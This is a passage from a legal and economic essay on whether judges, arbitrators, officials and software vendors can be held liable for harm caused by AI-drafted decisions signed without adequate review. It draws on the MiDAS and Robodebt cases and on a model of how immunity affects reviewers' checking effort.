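A judge who signs a machine's text unread looks a lot like that imaginary judge. Immunity protects judges' freedom to act on their own convictions, but a judge who has not considered a case has none about it. On this argument, such a judge should have qualified immunity at most, while a judge who read the draft and agreed with it would keep absolute immunity.

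The argument gives due weight to the purpose of immunity, but it overstates *Antoine*. The Court considered whether the reporter's job involved discretion, not whether she used any. A judge ruling on a motion has discretion, even if the judge neglects to use it. The imaginary judge felt obliged to copy every word, but no judge is obliged to accept a machine's draft.

*Jones v. King* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, supports the same conclusion. It concerned a Texas judge's handling of people called for jury service. The court considered how much discretion the task allowed and, according to Casemine, treated it as discretionary because Texas judges may excuse jurors for any reason they consider sufficient. It found the act judicial although only three of the four factors clearly favoured the judge.

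*Dennis v. Sparks* (1980) is an even bigger obstacle to suing a judge over a machine-written decision. The plaintiffs alleged that a Texas judge had taken a bribe to issue an injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the judge was immune, but allowed the suit against the people who had allegedly bribed him. A judge who sells a decision lets someone else determine the result, so it is hard to see why immunity should cover that judge but not one who carelessly lets a machine do so.

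Making immunity depend on whether a judge thought about a ruling would also be impractical, because a court would have to question the judge and the clerks and examine their drafts to find out. Nearly every losing party could demand this, and Phillips based his allegation on little more than capital letters. Judges would need to document their thinking in case someone sued, which is one of the burdens immunity exists to prevent.

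This objection is strong, but it is weaker for machine drafts than for the allegations of malice that worried the Court in *Bradley*. A judge's malice seldom leaves a record, whereas a drafting system can log when it produced a text, when the judge opened it and what the judge changed. A court could limit suits to cases where the plaintiff already has records showing that the judge signed the draft without opening it.

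Even that narrow exception would cause problems. Plaintiffs would rarely have the logs before they sued. A judge might have read a printed copy, or have decided the case at the hearing and told a clerk what the order should say. Courts would also have to explain why the exception did not apply to judges who sign a clerk's or lawyer's draft unread, since doing so takes no more thought.

Plaintiffs would not necessarily win even if a judge had only qualified immunity, because no decision has clearly established a right to a ruling that a human has thought about. Lower courts could not easily create an exception while *Stump* and *Mireles* remain good law, so any change would probably have to come from the U.S. Supreme Court or Congress.

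### Arbitrators who sign an unread award

The revised uniform Act gives arbitrators the same immunity as judges, so in American states that have adopted it, an arbitrator who signs an unread award should be immune if a judge who signs an unread ruling is. ICCA reports that thirteen other states use the original 1955 Act, which has no immunity provision, so arbitrators there must rely on other protection, such as court decisions.

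A claimant has one argument against an arbitrator that would not work against a judge. Some American courts would deny immunity to an arbitrator who never issues an award, and the claimant could argue that an arbitrator who let a machine decide the dispute never made an award either, especially as the parties had chosen and paid for a particular person's judgment. But a signed award resolves the dispute, at least until a court annuls it, while issuing no award leaves it unresolved. Most courts would probably treat the signature as the decision, as Navarro did.

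In England the outcome depends on what counts as bad faith, which the Arbitration Act does not define. In *Melton Medes v. Securities and Investments Board* (1995), a case about a financial regulator with similar protection, the judge took bad faith to mean malice or knowledge that one lacks the power to act. An arbitrator who trusts an AI system too much has neither. But if an arbitrator who has not opened the file signs an award stating that they have considered all the evidence, they are lying to the parties, who are paying for the work, and a court could reasonably call that bad faith. The claim would be stronger if the arbitrator also knew that the parties had forbidden the use of AI.

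Quebec's exception is wider. Under article 621 of its Code of Civil Procedure, arbitrators lose their protection if they act in bad faith or commit an intentional or gross fault. The Civil Code of Quebec defines gross fault as gross recklessness, gross carelessness or gross negligence, so a claimant does not have to prove dishonesty. An arbitrator who reads a draft carefully but misses one invented case has probably committed only an ordinary fault. Signing an award without reading it seems a fairly clear example of gross carelessness. An exclusion clause in the arbitrator's contract would not necessarily help, because the Civil Code does not let people exclude liability for material injury they cause by gross fault.

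The table gives the most likely results. They are predictions, since no court appears to have decided any of these situations.

| What the arbitrator did | United States | England | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft but missed a fake citation | Immune | Immune | Probably immune |
| Signed unread, trusting the AI system | Probably immune | Probably immune | Probably not immune |
| Signed unread and falsely stated that they had considered the evidence | Probably immune | Could lose immunity | Probably not immune |
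| Let AI write the award, knowing that the parties had forbidden it | Probably immune | Probably not immune | Probably not immune |

Even if an arbitrator has no immunity, the claimant must prove what the arbitrator did, which is difficult when the drafting took place in private. The claimant must also prove a loss. If a careful arbitrator would have reached the same result, the claimant may recover no more than the fee.

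There seems to be no reported suit for damages against an arbitrator over the use of AI. *LaPaglia v. Valve* and *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* are both disputes between the parties to an arbitration. That is not surprising, because a party harmed by a faulty award usually wants the award set aside first.

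## Who is liable when the signer is an official or the draft came from a vendor?

Most officials have only qualified immunity, so a person harmed by an official's machine-drafted decision should have a better chance of damages than one harmed by a judge's. The fullest test of this comes from Michigan, where the state, using a computer system, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state and two contractors eventually paid settlements, but none of the officials sued in federal court had to pay damages.

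### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared benefit payments with people's wages, going back six years. People claim benefits by the week, but its wage records were quarterly, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A woman draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would record her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter and treat her January benefits as improper.

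The system then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The program ignored a "no" to the first question. The second offered eight answers, but no option to say that the person had qualified for the benefits. Choosing "I needed the money" produced an automatic finding of fraud, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

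Failing to answer the agency's questionnaire within ten days also led to a finding of fraud, and most fraud findings arose this way, according to the US Department of Labor. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to old addresses or posted it to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check. The penalty was four times the benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo learned from her credit report that she owed $34,475.

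The agency later acknowledged that it had handled most cases in this period without any human review, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). MiDAS nevertheless automatically put the agency director's name on the notices, under the words "authorized by".

The state eventually reviewed the findings. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* gives the results:

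| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By algorithm alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these make about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher figure, 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic cases that the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups could have contained different kinds of cases, and an error rate of 44% is still terrible. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a likely reason for it. Halfway through the agency's review of the cases with staff involvement, 72% of its reversals concerned averaged quarterly wages. The staff had apparently accepted the same faulty figures as the program. Michigan has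 since prohibited fraud findings without human verification, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, but verification will not help much if the verifier starts from the machine's numbers.

### The case against the officials

In March 2017 Cahoo and other claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. They had to name individuals because the federal civil rights statute does not allow damages suits against a state.

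On the first appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit denied the officials immunity on the only claim it allowed to proceed, that the state had taken property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments, and the Sixth Circuit saw no reason to treat a computer's decision differently. It rejected the argument that the program was responsible, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself".

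In December 2020 the trial judge, David Lawson, refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, because whether notice was adequate depended on what each person had received. In his 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), he dismissed three more officials and one of the five plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs also had trouble proving the error rate. Their complaint had attributed the 93% figure to an Auditor General's report, as had the appeal judges in 2019. Lawson noted that the state had never produced such a report and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had taken the number from news articles.

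The two remaining officials were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director six months after the launch, and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policies and procedures group. Lawson denied them immunity because a jury could find that they had approved the defective questionnaires and notices.

The Sixth Circuit reversed him in June 2023 by two votes to one. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton noted that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits. MiDAS had accused them after their benefits ended, and the state took their money months or years later, after issuing notices that described the finding and gave them 30 days to challenge it. *Goldberg* did not clearly cover that sequence, and the plaintiffs could not cite a case that did. Sutton agreed that it "does not make sense" to let a program make findings about a person's intent, but held that this did not answer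 the legal question.

Batchelder dissented, arguing that the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding, and that before then it had offered the plaintiffs only a questionnaire that did not tell them what they had supposedly done. None of them had appealed, because they had either not received the notices or not understood them. State auditors found that more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered. Batchelder is persuasive that the right to appeal was of little use. Sutton answered that the two officials had no proven connection with the delivery of the notices or the unanswered calls.

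The four plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims, against two of the contractors, in January 2024 (Muyskens, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, 2024). They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both contractors said they would have won at trial, but no jury heard the case.

### Why qualified immunity was hard to overcome

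To show that a right was clearly established, plaintiffs usually need an earlier case with similar facts. Sutton wrote that the court would have reached the same result if employees had done every step by hand. That is a fair point, but automation tends to produce procedures that no court has examined. For example, the agency emailed some former claimants a generic message telling them to check their online accounts, and the plaintiffs could not cite any case that clearly prohibited this.

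The decision also did little to clarify the law for the next plaintiff, because the Sixth Circuit granted qualified immunity without deciding whether the official had violated the Constitution, as courts may do. Another agency could send similar notices, and its officials could again argue that no court has held such notices unconstitutional. The 2019 ruling still helps people whose current benefits a machine cuts off without a hearing, since Sutton said he would decide that case the same way again. An official who holds a proper hearing and then signs a machine's draft would be safer than Moffett-Massey was, because *Goldberg* requires a hearing.

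The plaintiffs' other problem was divided responsibility. Many people had contributed to MiDAS, and most of them could blame someone else. Under the civil rights statute, supervisors are liable only for their own misconduct, not for their staff's.

| Defendant | Role in MiDAS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSG Government Solutions | Helped write the specification, which required automatic decisions "without staff intervention"; recommended averaging wages | Settled |
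| FAST Enterprises | Configured almost all of the system and developed templates for its letters | Settled |
| Clay Tierney, technology director | Led the project | Dismissed; the complaint alleged nothing specific about him |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, director | Inherited the system; had final say over forms; switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 | Qualified immunity |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Advised against the automatic fraud rules; had a disputed role in approving forms | Qualified immunity |
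| Three managers in collections, bankruptcy and fraud investigation | Handled debts or investigations; did not set the policies | Dismissed |

Some of these people had behaved reasonably. Geskey had objected to the rules that produced the fraud findings, so Lawson would not hold him responsible for them. Moffett-Massey had turned off the automatic findings, which protected her from liability for that feature even though she had defended its legality to the Department of Labor. The manager who ran collections had no power to stop them. If one employee had decided all these cases by treating silence as guilt, the plaintiffs would have had an obvious person to sue.

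Responsibility is easier to assign when one person signs a decision, because the signature identifies them. But the signer could still blame the agency for choosing the tool or for leaving too little time to check its drafts.

### Who paid instead

Other claimants had sued the agency itself in Michigan's Court of Claims in 2015, so they did not need to work out which official was to blame. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four justices of the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that nobody could claim damages from it for violating the Michigan constitution. They held that people can sue the state for such violations unless the constitution gives another branch of government the task of providing a remedy, or another branch has already provided one that protects the right at least as well.

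The state settled for $20 million three months later. The news site Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people were to share the money, which works out to an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. The judge who approved the settlement in January 2024 called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those who qualified, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

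Most of the people MiDAS had accused did not qualify. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. Separately, the agency agreed in 2017 to refund $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

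All of this was public money. The legislature paid for the settlement. The refunds came partly from the agency's penalty and interest fund, which had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the small-business association SBAM's *UIA To Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned*. So the agency had been collecting large sums from the system that was making the mistakes. Moffett-Massey lost her post in January 2017, but the state moved her to "special projects" rather than dismissing her.

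*Bauserman* rests on Michigan's constitution, so it does not help people harmed by a federal agency. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the U.S. Supreme Court had just ruled the other way in *Egbert v. Boule*, which all but ended damages suits based directly on the federal Constitution.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended in much the same way, on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment of debts that often did not exist. It refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020, and a further A$475 million in 2025 after a royal commission exposed how much officials knew. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Some who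 still worked for the government faced fines or demotion, but those who had left, including two former heads of department, received no formal penalty. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. Taxpayers funded the compensation, and neither the disciplinary process nor the corruption inquiry could order an official to contribute.

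### Can the injured party sue the vendor?

A judge's immunity does not automatically protect everyone who influences the judge. *Dennis v. Sparks* allowed a suit against people accused of bribing a judge, and Lawson's 2021 decision in *Cahoo* suggests that a careless adviser might be liable too. CSG argued that it had only made recommendations, which the agency was free to reject. Lawson relied on *Warner v. Orange County*, a 1996 case in which a probation department recommended sending an offender to Alcoholics Anonymous, in violation of his religious freedom. The department blamed the sentencing judge, but the appeals court held the department responsible because judges naturally adopt such recommendations without investigating for themselves.

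On that reasoning, a vendor could not escape liability just because a judge signed its software's draft. But *Warner* and *Cahoo* were constitutional cases, and constitutional claims generally require that the defendant acted on behalf of the state. A contractor who builds an agency's decision system may meet that requirement, but a company whose general-purpose chatbot is used by a law clerk is unlikely to. A person harmed by the chatbot's draft would need a claim under ordinary private law.

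Contract law gives the losing party little help against the vendor. The vendor's contract is with the court, agency or arbitrator who uses the tool, and it usually limits what they can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, cap its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. They also forbid customers to use output about a person to make legal decisions about that person. The losing party has not agreed to these terms, so they are not bound by them but cannot sue under them either. The customer could sue, but has normally lost no money from a wrong decision.

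That leaves negligence, which is difficult to claim because a wrong decision usually causes *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award damages for it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason in 1931, when he refused to make accountants liable to a lender that had relied on their careless audit. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

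Cardozo's concern applies less to a draft judgment, because the people it can harm are mostly the parties to the case and the sum in dispute roughly limits their loss. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer who carelessly writes a bad reference can owe damages to the former employee, even though someone else reads the reference and decides not to hire them. The maker of a drafting tool built for a particular court is in a somewhat similar position. The argument for liability is weaker with a general chatbot, whose maker does not know that a judge is using it and has warned users to check its answers.

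Vendors can also blame the user. *GPT, Esquire* recounts that the insurer Nippon sued OpenAI after a woman used ChatGPT to try to reopen a case she had settled, filing 21 motions. OpenAI replied in July 2026 that the insurer should direct its complaints at the woman, not the tool she used (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer’s Pro Se Legal Advice Suit*, 2026). If a vendor made the same argument about a judge's order and won, the injured party would have nobody to sue, because the judge would be immune.

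Mealey's reports that the New York judge who held court officials immune in July 2026 declined to take jurisdiction over the product liability claims against OpenAI in the same suit. The judge therefore did not decide whether vendors are liable.

### The two European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a third party's mistake contributed to the damage, so a judge's failure to check a draft would not reduce what the vendor owes.

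However, the directive compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. If a court wrongly orders a tenant to pay €20,000 because of a defective draft, the tenant cannot recover the money under the directive. A tenant who developed clinical depression as a result could claim for the illness, but would have to prove the connection. Companies cannot claim at all, which rules out most parties to commercial arbitration.

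The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

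The proposal's withdrawal probably makes little difference to liability for machine-drafted judgments. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then assessed it and acted. A vendor would have argued that this exclusion covered every draft a judge signs. The injured party could have replied that a judge who signs a draft without reading it has not assessed it, but would have needed evidence that this had happened.

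### Arbitral institutions that supply their own tool

The American Arbitration Association both administers cases and supplies the system that drafts the awards in its AI arbitrator service. This may give it better protection from liability than a software company that sells a similar product. The revised uniform Act protects an arbitration organisation only when it is "acting in that capacity". American courts already protect organisations when they appoint arbitrators or collect fees, and the association could argue that drafting an award is closer to deciding a case than either of those tasks. A claimant could answer that the association designed and trained the system before the dispute began, as any software developer would.

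The institution has the better argument for immunity when the complaint concerns a particular award, because losing parties could otherwise attack the decision by suing over the draft. Immunity is less likely to cover a claim that the institution misled customers about the system's accuracy, since American courts have allowed false advertising claims against arbitration companies.

English law gives institutions less protection. Under section 74 of the Arbitration Act 1996, they are not liable for how they appoint or nominate an arbitrator unless they act in bad faith, nor for the arbitrator's conduct merely because they made the appointment. Neither protection easily covers supplying defective drafting software. A claimant who got past section 74 would still face the restrictions on recovering pure economic loss, and probably an exclusion clause in the institution's rules. Unlike a litigant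 harmed by a court's software, a party to an arbitration has usually agreed to those rules.

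## What does the economics of negligence predict about a reviewer who cannot be sued?

The threat of paying damages gives people a reason to be careful, and economists have a standard model of how much care it produces. The model predicts that reviewers who cannot be sued will check drafts too little. Whether this leaves the parties worse off than when people wrote decisions by hand also depends on how accurate the drafting tool is.

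### How much care is enough

The best-known version of the model comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under this rule, now called the *Hand formula*, an owner who could remove a 1% risk of a $10,000 loss should spend up to $100 to do so.

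Most precautions are a matter of degree. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the Harvard economist Shavell (2002) gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. With no care, it happens 15% of the time. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the risk to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. Moderate care is best because it prevents an expected loss of 5 at a cost of 3, while high care costs another 3 and prevents an expected loss of only 2 more. Some accidents therefore still happen at the best level of care. In this example, someone who never has to pay for accidents will take no care, since precautions cost them money and bring them no benefit.

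In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) lets x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, and at that level one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Strict liability, which makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, leads them to choose this level because their own costs then equal society's. A negligence rule has the same effect if courts set the required level of care correctly, because meeting the standard costs less than falling short of it and paying damages.

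For a reviewer, care mostly means time spent reading the draft, the file and the cited sources. A reviewer who bore the whole loss L from a wrong decision would keep checking until another hour was worth as much as the harm it would prevent. Immunity replaces L with a smaller private stake, k, which includes the embarrassment of being reversed on appeal and, presumably for most judges, the wish to get cases right. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, assume both motives in their model of how hard trial judges work. Arbitrators also need repeat business, and Epstein notes that parties don't have to reappoint one who performs badly.

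The model predicts that immunity reduces care only to the extent that k is smaller than L, without assuming that judges are lazy. A judge who felt the parties' losses as keenly as personal losses would have a k as large as L, and would check as much as a judge who had to pay damages. Nobody has measured k, but it would have to be very large to match the sums at stake in many cases.

### A worked example

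Suppose, for illustration, that a machine draft is wrong with probability q, and that an error in the signed decision costs a party $100,000. Each hour of checking costs $200 of the reviewer's time. If there is an error, s hours of checking catch it with probability 1 − exp(−s), so the first hour catches 63% of errors and each further hour catches 63% of those that remain. An error that survives costs the reviewer personally $6,000.

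If 5% of drafts are wrong, each hour of checking has these benefits:

| Hour of checking | Expected harm to the parties it prevents | Expected loss to the reviewer it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,161 | $190 |
| Second | $1,163 | $70 |
| Third | $428 | $26 |
| Fourth | $157 | $9 |

Each of the first three hours of review is worth far more to the parties than the $200 it costs, but for the reviewer, even the first full hour costs slightly more than it saves.

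Checking for s hours costs $200 × s and leaves expected harm of qL × exp(−s). The sum is smallest when s = ln(qL/200), which is 3.2 hours for this tool. The reviewer makes the same calculation with k in place of L and stops after ln(qk/200) hours, or about 24 minutes. That leaves the parties with expected harm of $3,333 per decision, compared with $200 after 3.2 hours of checking.

Now suppose a better tool makes errors in only 1% of drafts. The optimal checking time falls to 1.6 hours. But an unchecked draft now costs the reviewer an expected $60, too little to justify any checking, so the reviewer signs without reading and the expected harm is $1,000.

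To judge whether the parties have gained or lost from the tools, suppose that decisions written without the tools were wrong 2% of the time, for an expected harm of $2,000 per decision.

| | Tool with 5% errors | Tool with 1% errors | Writing by hand (2% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | – |
| Time the reviewer chooses | 0.4 hours | None | – |
| Expected harm with the best checking | $200 | $200 | – |
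| Expected harm in practice | $3,333 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The first tool makes the parties worse off even though the reviewer does some checking, while the second makes them better off even though nobody checks. Whether a judge reads the draft is therefore a poor guide to whether the change has hurt the parties. But the second tool still leaves five times as much harm as it would with proper checking, so there is still a case for giving reviewers a reason to check even when a tool is accurate.

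The model also implies that improving a poor tool may not help the parties. If the first tool's error rate fell from 5% to 4%, the reviewer would cut checking from 24 minutes to 11, and the expected harm would still be $3,333. The reviewer would take the whole benefit as free time. Further improvements would reduce the parties' expected harm only once the error rate drops below about 3.3%, where the reviewer stops checking altogether.

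With the first tool, the 24 minutes of checking leave the reviewer only about $19 better off than signing unread, so a small change in the reviewer's circumstances could end the checking. A judge with thousands of open cases might value an hour at $400 and would then sign without reading, as would a judge who believed that the tool was wrong 3% of the time rather than 5%. In both cases the expected harm would rise to $5,000. A judge with a private stake of $50,000 would check for two and a half hours, which would reduce the expected harm to $400.

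The judge's time is also a cost. If writing a decision by hand takes ten hours, it uses $2,000 of the judge's time, which brings the total cost, including expected harm, to $4,000. With the first tool, the total is about $3,400. Society as a whole would gain slightly from this tool even though the parties would be worse off, because the saving in the judge's time would exceed their extra losses. A court with a long backlog might reasonably want that saving, but the parties did not agree to bear those losses.

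### The reading that writing required

An immune judge who writes by hand makes fewer errors than the same judge with the first tool, even though immunity and k are the same in both cases. This is because nobody can write a decision without learning something about the case. The writer has to find out who the parties are, what the witnesses said and which precedents support the result. Even a judge with no private stake in the outcome has to read some of the file to produce a plausible text.

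A judge who writes a decision has to read the file first. With machine drafting, the text exists before any person has read the file, so the reviewer can skip reading it. Immunity may therefore have had little effect on care when judges wrote their own decisions, and may have a much larger effect now, although the law has not changed.

Judges gave up some of this protection long before AI, by signing drafts from clerks and lawyers. But a clerk who writes a draft has normally read the file and wants to keep the judge's good opinion, and a lawyer's proposed order usually goes to an opponent with every reason to object. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator restores part of the protection by asking each side to confirm the summary of its own submissions. On this model, that check is sensible because the parties bear the full loss from a mistake, but it does not cover the reasoning.

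### When people stop writing and stop checking

The worked example assumes that the reviewer receives a machine draft, but many judges can decide whether to use a machine at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, March 2026), a mathematical paper, models that decision together with the decision whether to check the machine's work. It covers workers in general, including those in medicine, finance and law.

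In the model, a worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to an AI system, and s, the effort spent checking its output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in how easily they can do the task themselves and in how reliably they catch the AI's errors. The institution that employs them gains or loses more from the result than they do, and bears only part of the burden of their effort.

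Huang and colleagues prove that each worker will do one of three things: work by hand, delegate and verify, or delegate without verifying. Workers do not mix manual work and delegation because the benefit of delegating changes linearly with the amount delegated, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better still. A tiny change in the worker's ability or the tool's accuracy can therefore move a worker from writing everything by hand to delegating all of it.

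This is also why better AI can lower quality. In the paper's main numerical illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose the task takes a worker 1 unit of effort, and the worker checks too poorly for verification to be worthwhile. Delegating would save that unit but reduce the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4, so this worker does the task by hand.

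Then the AI system's success rate rises to 70%. By delegating, the worker now loses only 0.7 from the lower chance of success and still saves 1 in effort, so the worker hands over the task and does not check the result. The task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The institution loses 1.3 and gains only 0.3 from the saved effort, because in this illustration it bears 30% of the burden of effort. The worker has chosen rationally and has not overestimated the tool. Workers who are good at catching errors do better, because they can delegate and still correct the result.

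In this model, the danger is a tool good enough that workers are tempted to rely on it but less accurate than they are. Once the tool's success rate exceeds the worker's own, delegation improves the result even if nobody checks the output. The same is true of the second tool in the worked example, which made fewer errors than a person writing by hand.

A start-up cost can produce a similar sudden switch in the worked example. Suppose the reviewer must spend 15 minutes, or $50, learning the file before any checking is useful. At an error rate of 6.5%, checking is still worthwhile for the reviewer, and the expected harm is $3,333. If a better tool lowers the error rate to 6%, the reviewer's benefit from checking falls to about $42. That is less than the start-up cost, so the reviewer signs the draft without reading it, and the expected harm rises to $6,000.

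Huang and colleagues tested whether the main pattern holds when they relax their assumptions. If delegating more of the work carries an extra cost, some workers delegate only part of a task, but those who check badly can still do harm. Workers who overestimate the AI system are more likely to delegate too much. Time limits can also push workers to delegate or to check less.

The model may understate the problem for protected reviewers. In its illustration, the worker has more than half of the institution's stake in a correct result, while the reviewer in the worked example has 6% of the parties' stake. An employer can also reward or dismiss a worker more easily than a court can reward or dismiss a judge.

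The paper offers little direct evidence that people behave this way. It applies the model to one clinician from a dataset on reading chest X-rays. The clinician was completely right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI system's output, and took about a third less time with it. This matches the risk described in the model, but with only 38 cases, the difference is two X-rays. Huang and colleagues say that the exercise shows how to fit the model to data and does not test its causal claims. How much people check legal decisions when they sign them would have to be studied separately.

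### The case for liability

If carelessness comes from the gap between k and L, letting injured parties sue is the obvious remedy. A reviewer who had to pay the full $100,000 for each error would check the first tool's drafts for the ideal 3.2 hours. Victims would receive compensation, and because they would bring the cases themselves, enforcement would not depend on judges' willingness to discipline their colleagues.

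A moderate version would make judges liable only for grave errors that no conscientious judge would make. These might include applying a repealed statute, or getting the facts so wrong that the decision seems to concern a different case. Judges would stay immune for ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging an honest witness, and for any reasonable reading of the law. The Mississippi order that relied on declarations from four people who were not in the record would be a strong candidate for liability.

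Even partial liability can reduce harm. When the reviewer does some checking, the expected harm in the worked example is 200L/k, so doubling the private stake, k, halves the harm. Raising k from $6,000 to $10,000 would reduce the first tool's expected harm to $2,000, the same as writing by hand, and raising it to $20,000 would reduce the harm to $1,000. With the second tool, however, k would have to exceed $20,000 before the reviewer did any checking at all. These figures assume that each hour catches the same share of the remaining errors, but modest penalties would reduce harm substantially whenever the first hour of checking is the most productive.

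Courts would still have to decide whether a reviewer had been careless. Shavell points out that a negligence rule cannot control aspects of care that courts cannot observe. A drafting system's log might show that a judge had the draft open for three hours, but not whether the judge was reading it. Judges who feared a suit could leave the file open while they did something else. Fake citations are easier to deal with, because a court can see from the decision itself that nobody looked them up.

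A negligence rule would also leave judges free to use AI in unsuitable cases. In Shavell's model, people who take the required care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they engage in risky activities too often. Similarly, a judge who checked every draft properly would have no financial reason to ask whether AI should draft the decision in a complicated custody case.

Strict liability would solve both problems, since the judge would pay for every error regardless of how it happened. But in the worked example, even a judge who did the ideal amount of checking would owe an average of $200 per decision, or $100,000 a year for 500 decisions. Few people would take the job unless the government paid them more or covered the damages, and covering the damages would give judges less reason to be careful.

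### Defensive judging

The most serious objection to liability is that it could change what judges decide as well as how carefully they decide it. A judge who decides a $10 million dispute correctly receives the same salary as one who gets it wrong. If judges had to pay for their errors, they would bear the losses from their work without sharing the gains.

Epstein compares this to a doctor who saves a hundred lives and negligently loses one. If the doctor must pay the full cost of the death but receives only a small part of the value of the lives saved, the work leaves the doctor poorer. An official in that position may resign despite being good at the job, or investigate far too much at public expense.

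In *Discussion* (1978), the edited transcript of a seminar of lawyers and economists, the economist Charles Goetz explained that liability is meant to make officials do the same work more carefully, but that they can also reduce their risk by doing different work. They may avoid a valuable task because it occasionally goes badly wrong. They may also prefer many small errors, none of them worth a lawsuit, to a rare large one, even if the small errors do more damage in total.

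A judge who feared being sued would have a similar reason to choose the ruling least likely to provoke a suit. In a dispute between a bank and a tenant, the bank can more easily afford to sue the judge, so ruling for the bank is safer. Where only one side could sue, as in many benefits cases, judges would have a reason to favour that side. Favouring the party more likely to sue would not make decisions more accurate.

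Machine drafting could add another distortion. A judge who wrongly rejects the machine's proposed result may look more blameworthy than one who wrongly accepts it. If courts treated the draft as a sign of what a reasonable judge would do, liability could encourage judges to follow the machine even when they had good reasons to disagree. This is speculative, but a liability rule would need to guard against it, because human review is meant to catch the machine's errors.

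The economist Mancur Olson argued at the seminar that officials would take the kinds of care that help in court, such as keeping more records, and neglect others that matter just as much. He also thought that officials already try harder to avoid conspicuous mistakes than harmful ones. His example was an official who refused to fund a cold-storage plant that fishing communities near Nome, Alaska, said they needed. The press would probably have made fun of a freezer in Alaska. A judge with an hour to review a draft might spend all of it checking citations, because a fake citation is conspicuous and a poor judgment about a witness is easy to miss.

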